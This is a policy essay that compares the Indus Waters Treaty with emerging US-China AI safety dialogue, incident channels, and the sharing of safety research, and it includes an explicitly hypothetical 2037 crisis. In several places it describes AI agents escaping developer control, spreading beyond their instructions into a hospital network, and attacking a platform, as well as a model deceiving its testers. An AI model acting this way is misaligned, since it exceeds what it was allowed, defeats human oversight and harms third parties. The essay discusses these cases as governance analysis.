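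In the successful cases, countries worked together more closely on water and had political openings that India and Pakistan lacked. Israel and Jordan used contacts over water to build trust in the 1980s, then drew on them when peace talks became possible in the 1990s. After their leaders decided to improve relations in the early 2000s, Türkiye and Syria worked together on flood prevention and then on shared hydropower. These joint projects did not prevent cooperation from breaking down when the Syrian civil war began in 2011.

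River treaties seem to increase cooperation over rivers. Brochmann (2012), in *Signing River Treaties*, found this in a study of all the world's international river basins from 1948 to 1999. The finding fits the first half-century of the Indus treaty well, since the commission kept meeting and its work stayed limited to the rivers.

The wider evidence is still thin. Bohmelt and Bakaki (2026), in *Peace treaties environmental provisions and conflict recurrence*, describe it as dispersed and name the two 2018 studies among only a few broad comparisons. They analyse more than 1,000 peace treaties since the end of the Cold War and find that environmental clauses are associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict. But people who sign a peace treaty have already decided to try to stop fighting, whereas India and Pakistan wrote the Indus treaty because they could share out the rivers without making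 that decision.

### Success or failure

One view is that the treaty achieved its purpose. In 1951 Lilienthal feared that a dispute over the canals would lead to war. India and Pakistan have since fought over Kashmir and exchanged strikes after an attack, but they have never fought a war over water. Dividing the rivers also gave both countries enough certainty to build dams and canals, and India's suspension of the treaty has not undone that. On this view, it is unfair to blame a water treaty for the state of Kashmir, especially since both governments insisted on keeping the two issues separate.

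Whether the treaty prevented a war is less certain. As Ide notes, researchers quickly refuted the idea that states commonly go to war over water, so there may have been no war to prevent. But the Indus was a more dangerous case than most, as the stoppage of 1948 showed. The treaty almost certainly reduced the danger, though nobody can say how likely a war was.

The opposite view is that a treaty that left the conflict alone was bound to be drawn into it eventually. The rivers run through Kashmir, so India could not build on them without touching the dispute, and Pakistan associated any upstream dam with war. The treaty also fell well short of what Nehru had hoped for. At the signing, according to King's Global Affairs, he said that its psychological and emotional benefits mattered more than its material ones.

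It is too strong to say that the treaty was bound to break down. It lasted 65 years, through three wars and the Mumbai attack, and the nuclear agreement is still working under the same hostility. If Black had insisted on dealing with Kashmir first, there would probably have been no treaty, since Nehru would not connect the two questions and no Kashmir settlement was in sight. But the critics are right about how the treaty broke down. India and Pakistan had built so little else together that India could suspend it without risking much, and few people in India had a reason to defend it.

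Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (April 2026) argued that restoring the treaty could be "a powerful foundation for rebuilding trust" and could help bring lasting peace. It said the treaty had been a stabilizing force in the wider relationship. The statistical studies offer only limited support for this argument, because water cooperation has its clearest effects where relations are already improving. Mirumachi is also more cautious, arguing that a treaty channels the politics of a river only as long as both sides accept it. She expects the next stage to depend more on discussion than on the 1960 text.

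The case for restoring the treaty is stronger if the aim is to avoid a crisis. Chatham House warns that the danger will grow if India gains more storage while water becomes scarcer. India could begin by sending Pakistan the monthly river and reservoir data again. India would give up very little by doing so, and Pakistan could check much of the data against its own readings at Marala.

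## What lasting but narrow cooperation would mean for AI safety between rivals

The United States and China have agreed on much less about AI than India and Pakistan did about water. Their officials met once in 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. None of this is a treaty, but like India and Pakistan in 1951, the two rivals are trying to cooperate on a technical matter while they compete over nearly everything around it.

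### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they saw as Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, which already covered the advanced chips used to train AI systems. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another.

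Biden and Xi got a clearer result in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither had announced any plan to do otherwise, so they probably gave up little by agreeing, and they set up no way to check compliance.

Under Donald Trump the talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the September round of economic consultations, evidently not counting the Geneva talks. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the discussion. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced that the dialogue would continue. *U.S. And China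 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Both texts promise a channel for incidents and another exchange, which the Americans expected by November and the Chinese in November.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the summit probably did not count as the exchange, because on 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported, without naming its source, that the two sides had confirmed a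 separate round for 27 November, but a planned date does not show that the officials met.

The Shenzhen summit produced two further vague promises. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The new understanding covers far more than the 2024 sentence, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from one American official's description. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander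 could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack.

Trump made the other promise the next day, when he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The incident channel is the most practical of these arrangements. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent wants the two governments to agree on how to handle runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* adds the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups. But in September the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what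 information they would share. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### The missing parts

The table compares these arrangements with the working parts of the Indus treaty.

| Part | Indus Waters Treaty | Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Dialogue and channel, September 2026 |
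|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided subject | Three rivers for each country | None | None, though it reserves one decision for humans | None |
| Standing body | Permanent Indus Commission | None | None | A dialogue within the trade talks |
| Duty to share data | River data every month | None | None | Alerts about serious incidents, still undefined |
| Outside decision-maker | Neutral expert or Court of Arbitration | None | None | None |
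| Exit rule | Only another ratified treaty can end it | None | None | None announced |
| Outside money | Fund for Pakistan's new canals and dams | None | None | None |

The AI channel's lack of an outside decision-maker may not be a weakness at this stage. The neutral expert and the court became one of India's main grievances against the treaty, while the agreement on nuclear installations has no court and is still working. That agreement has a fixed date and fixed contents, which the AI channel lacks. No source on the AI talks makes this comparison, but it suggests that an agreed form and a regular test of the line would be more useful at first than a tribunal.

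A more serious problem is that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. India and Pakistan set up a commission for the rivers that was separate from trade, whereas the American and Chinese officials who discuss AI also discuss tariffs and minerals. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* gives its new deadline as January. Another inference is that if the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would probably stop too, even if neither government had any complaint about the dialogue.

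So far the arrangement has survived some pressure. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents met anyway, and the Chinese account records a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. This is a mild test, however, because the pledge required nothing specific of either side.

### What rivals could share

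Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges pose a difficulty that sharing river data did not, because some AI safety research also helps its recipient build a better AI system. A reading of the Chenab's flow helps Pakistan plan its irrigation but doesn't help it build a better dam.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. The danger depends on the topic, and the paper concludes that suitable areas for cooperation may include shared protocols and verification mechanisms, which are ways of checking that developers or governments are doing what they have promised.

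Verification methods and protocols look like safer topics. A verification method is useful only if both sides trust it, so neither gains much by keeping it secret. A protocol can be as simple as a form for reporting an incident, which might cover when the incident began, what the AI system did outside its instructions, which networks it reached and whether it was still running. A rival would learn very little from the answers about how to train a model.

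Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A government that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon could safely tell a rival that it runs such a test and roughly how specialists grade the answers. But the questions, and the techniques used to get around a model's refusals, might be a guide to making the weapon. The two governments could share the outline and keep the questions secret, but each would then have to take the other's results on trust.

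In the Indus cases, the neutral expert and the court both received India's reservoir logbooks, which remain confidential. A neutral laboratory could similarly examine AI test results that neither government would publish. But those results would be more valuable to steal than reservoir readings, and it would be hard to find a laboratory that both Washington and Beijing trusted with them.

Research on making models follow instructions is even more awkward to share. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique. It trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and it later helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. A rival that received such a method early would get a system that was both safer and more useful.

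Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offer a way to estimate this overlap. They combined many models' scores on standard tests of ability into one measure of general capability, then calculated how closely the models' scores on safety tests followed it. Scores on many of the safety tests rose with general capability, so a higher score might show only that a model was more capable. Scores on other safety tests had little connection with it. A government could use this method to look for research topics that carry less risk. The correlation alone would not show whether a particular technique was safe to share, because it describes existing models and not the effect of giving the technique to somebody else.

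The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on researchers from several countries including the United States and China, is more hopeful. It argues that competitors have a common interest in some safety research, as rival aircraft makers do in preventing crashes. The comparison is fair for accidents that frighten customers away from the whole industry, but weaker for military systems, where one side may welcome the other's failures.

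Governments met the same problem with nuclear weapons. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, spoke publicly about coded locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without authorization, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks, for fear of revealing too much about its own weapons. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that a government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a complex safety system requires long contact between specialists, which makes secrets harder to protect. On that reasoning, the United States and China could begin with reporting forms and general testing practice, and leave joint work on AI models until much later, if they attempt it at all.

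### A first step, a good in itself, or a cover

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November 2026, treats the US-China dialogue as a first step towards restraint. Now that the two countries have agreed to talk about risks, he wants them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Talks about risk would then lead to duties that could delay a product. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described the dialogue as a pathway to "AI for good and for all" while insisting that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

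The Indus record gives little support to this hope of spillover. In 65 years, cooperation between India and Pakistan over water did not extend to Kashmir. Ide's study of rival states found that environmental agreements helped reconciliation only where it had already begun. The United States and China may be closer to meeting that condition than India and Pakistan were in 1960. The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, and their armed forces are talking regularly. But these contacts depend heavily on the two presidents' good relationship, and their governments are still restricting each other's access to technology.

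Cooperation might spread in a more modest way. The nuclear installations agreement led to notices of military exercises and missile tests, and an AI incident channel might similarly lead to advance notice of large cyber exercises or of tests that could look like an attack. Each step would add another notice without requiring either country to build less. No source draws this parallel.

Bessent is the clearest defender of narrow cooperation as a good in itself. He told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he also said that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking an advantage.

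The Indus case best supports this view. The treaty was a case of encapsulation, but it was still worth having because Pakistan's farmers got their water. However, the treaty delivered water every day, while an alert channel is useful only when something goes wrong, so both governments may be slow to notice if it decays. For example, the telephone number for a line may be out of date after three years without use.

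Fewer named people argue that such talks are a cover for racing. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic US representative, comes close. According to VOA, she wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. She has not said that the talks hide anything, but an alert line between two countries that are both speeding up AI development would look like a distraction to someone with her aims. Such critics could point to Trump, who has promised joint guardrails but has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

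American critics of engagement suspect the opposite, that China could use safety talks to learn about American systems or to get chip controls relaxed. Bucknall and his colleagues acknowledge that some people see cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security. The complaints Chinese officials made in Geneva show that they connect the subjects, though American officials do too.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the argument about cover more generally, claiming that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. The 2024 nuclear statement fits this description well, but the Indus treaty does not, because India paid £62 million and changed the design of several dams.

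The treaty also did not hide the rivalry between India and Pakistan. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and both countries tested weapons in 1998, while the water commission carried on without affecting the decisions to test. But the treaty gave both countries the confidence to build dams, and an incident channel could similarly encourage faster AI development. Officials who believe they can contain an accident may feel more comfortable letting companies move quickly, even if everyone involved in the channel sincerely wants to reduce the danger. This is an inference from the Indus case, and there is no evidence yet that the channel has had this effect.

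### A hypothetical agreement and a crisis in 2037

The following case is hypothetical, and its terms, events and probabilities are invented.

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China sign an agreement on AI incidents. If either government learns that an AI system in its territory has escaped its developer's control and may reach the other country's networks, it must warn the other government within 24 hours. Each country names one commissioner. The commissioners' offices staff a hotline day and night, exchange a test message every week and meet every January. The agreement does not address chips, military systems or the size of models. Either country may leave after giving a year's notice.

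The agreement works for ten years, and the commissioners exchange a dozen warnings in that time. In one case, a Chinese company tells an AI agent to look for flaws in the company's own servers, and the agent spreads to a hospital network in Ohio. The Chinese commissioner sends the addresses the agent is using, and American engineers block them the same afternoon. Without the warning, officials in Washington might have spent days wondering whether the Chinese army was attacking hospitals, and some would have wanted to retaliate.

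The agreement does not restrict most of the rivalry. Both countries train much more powerful systems in these years, spy on each other's laboratories and put AI into more weapons. The agreement does not cover accidents that stay within one country. It also cannot help with a failure that nobody recognizes, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers, because the commissioner would have nothing to report.

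In 2037 the United States approves a large sale of arms to Taiwan, and China begins naval exercises around the island. During the exercises an intrusion cuts the power at a port in California, and investigators trace it to a data centre in China. The Chinese commissioner warns that an AI agent has escaped, and American officials have to decide whether to believe the warning.

Their answer depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability they assign, before any message, to the attack being deliberate. Let *a* be the chance that China sends a warning after a real accident, and *f* the chance that it sends a false one to disguise a deliberate attack. By Bayes' rule, if a warning arrives, their probability that the attack was deliberate should be *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*a*). If no warning arrives, it should be *p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

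| Situation | *p* | *a* | *f* | Belief in an attack after a warning | Belief in an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Taiwan crisis, warning cannot be checked | 90% | 80% | 60% | 87% | 95% |
| Taiwan crisis, warning can be checked | 90% | 80% | 5% | 36% | 98% |

In an ordinary year, a warning cuts the suspicion of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. During the crisis the same warning barely lowers it, because officials already expect an attack and think China would lie about one. The warning becomes useful again only if they can check it, because checking makes a false warning risky to send. China could hand over the agent's activity logs for American engineers to compare with records from the port.

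Silence becomes more dangerous once the two countries expect warnings. In the ordinary year, it raises suspicion from 50 to 80 per cent. If China stopped sending warnings as a political protest, American officials might mistake the next accident for an attack. India faced a mild form of this problem over the flood of July 2026, after it had stopped sharing routine data.

### How linkage could end it

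China has already linked talks with the United States to other disputes, mostly over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled talks on safety at sea and suspended others on climate change and drugs. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

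Some of these contacts have returned. The maritime working group resumed in April 2024 and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials from both countries had also discussed crisis communications in Washington earlier that month. The record suggests that a suspension need not be permanent, but also that China may suspend contacts meant for a crisis just as one begins.

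In the hypothetical, China might first cancel the January meeting but leave the line open. Members of Congress might then ask why the United States was still helping China to contain its accidents. They would have a precedent, because Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with the Chinese government since 2011. Finally, one president could suspend the agreement until the other country changed its policy on Taiwan. The rule requiring a year's notice before leaving would offer little protection, because a government can suspend an agreement, as India did in 2025, and say that it has not left.

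A crisis over chips could end the agreement more quickly. Chips are much more closely connected to AI incidents than terrorism is to rivers, and the same officials may deal with both chips and incidents. If the United States cut off all chip sales, China could reasonably ask why it should help make American AI safer. Relations were already moving in this direction at the end of November 2026, when three American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing called the latest limits on chip access "economic coercion".

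India kept sending flood warnings after 2025, which suggests one safeguard for an AI agreement. The agreement could separate urgent warnings from everything else in the same way, and require them to continue through embassies even if one government suspends the meetings. Governments could still link the agreement to other disputes, but one that wanted to protest would have something less dangerous to stop than the warnings.

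### Where the comparison is weakest

Water is easier to measure than AI capabilities. Indian and Pakistani engineers could disagree about who should have the Chenab and still agree on what a cubic metre of water was. A model's score on a test depends on the questions, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try to get its best performance. A mediator also could not divide capabilities as the treaty divided the rivers, by giving one country mathematics and the other biology, and Pakistan's replacement canals have no clear equivalent in AI either.

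This objection is strongest against an agreement to limit AI systems. Notification requires the two sides to recognize an event, which is easier than measuring ability, though they could still disagree about whether an agent had escaped control. Unlike water, information remains available to the government that gives it away. That makes sharing easier, but a government cannot take back a method it regrets sharing.

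AI also changes far faster than a river. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement covers AI systems above a fixed amount of computing power, and that the amount used by the leading systems doubles every year. After ten years they would use 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the threshold would cover many systems that nobody worried about any more. Washington has already had to change its controls on the sale of advanced chips to China because Chinese companies got around them by renting computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

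The Indus treaty adapted slowly, and India and Pakistan were still arguing in the 2020s about provisions from 1960. An AI agreement would need more flexibility, perhaps with technical lists that commissioners could revise each year. But frequent revision would give each side regular chances to renegotiate the terms.

Private companies are probably the greatest difficulty. Governments and public bodies control the large dams on the Indus, so a commissioner can usually get the data if his government wants to share it. In the United States, the companies that develop AI hold most of the information about incidents and may take time to understand them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were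 probably responsible. For a week after the attack ended, the American government could not have sent an accurate warning about who had caused it, even through a good channel.

Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for that attack and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, but assigning blame does not get a report to Washington. California's law of 2025 on advanced AI gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A promise to warn China within 24 hours would mean little unless companies had to report to their own government sooner. The same is true of China, although the authorities there may find it easier to demand the information.

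Finally, each country is upstream of the other in some respect. The United States holds a position something like India's over advanced chips, and China holds one over minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. China is also trying to depend less on American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that American licences allow them to buy because they wanted to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. An escaped AI agent could spread from either country to the other, so each has a reason to want warnings from the other.

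That mutual exposure makes the nuclear installations agreement a better model for AI than the water treaty, though no source on the AI talks proposes using it. Reactors don't move, so a list of them is usually still accurate a year later. The United States and China, however, would have to agree on what to report about AI systems that their developers may have replaced by the next annual meeting.
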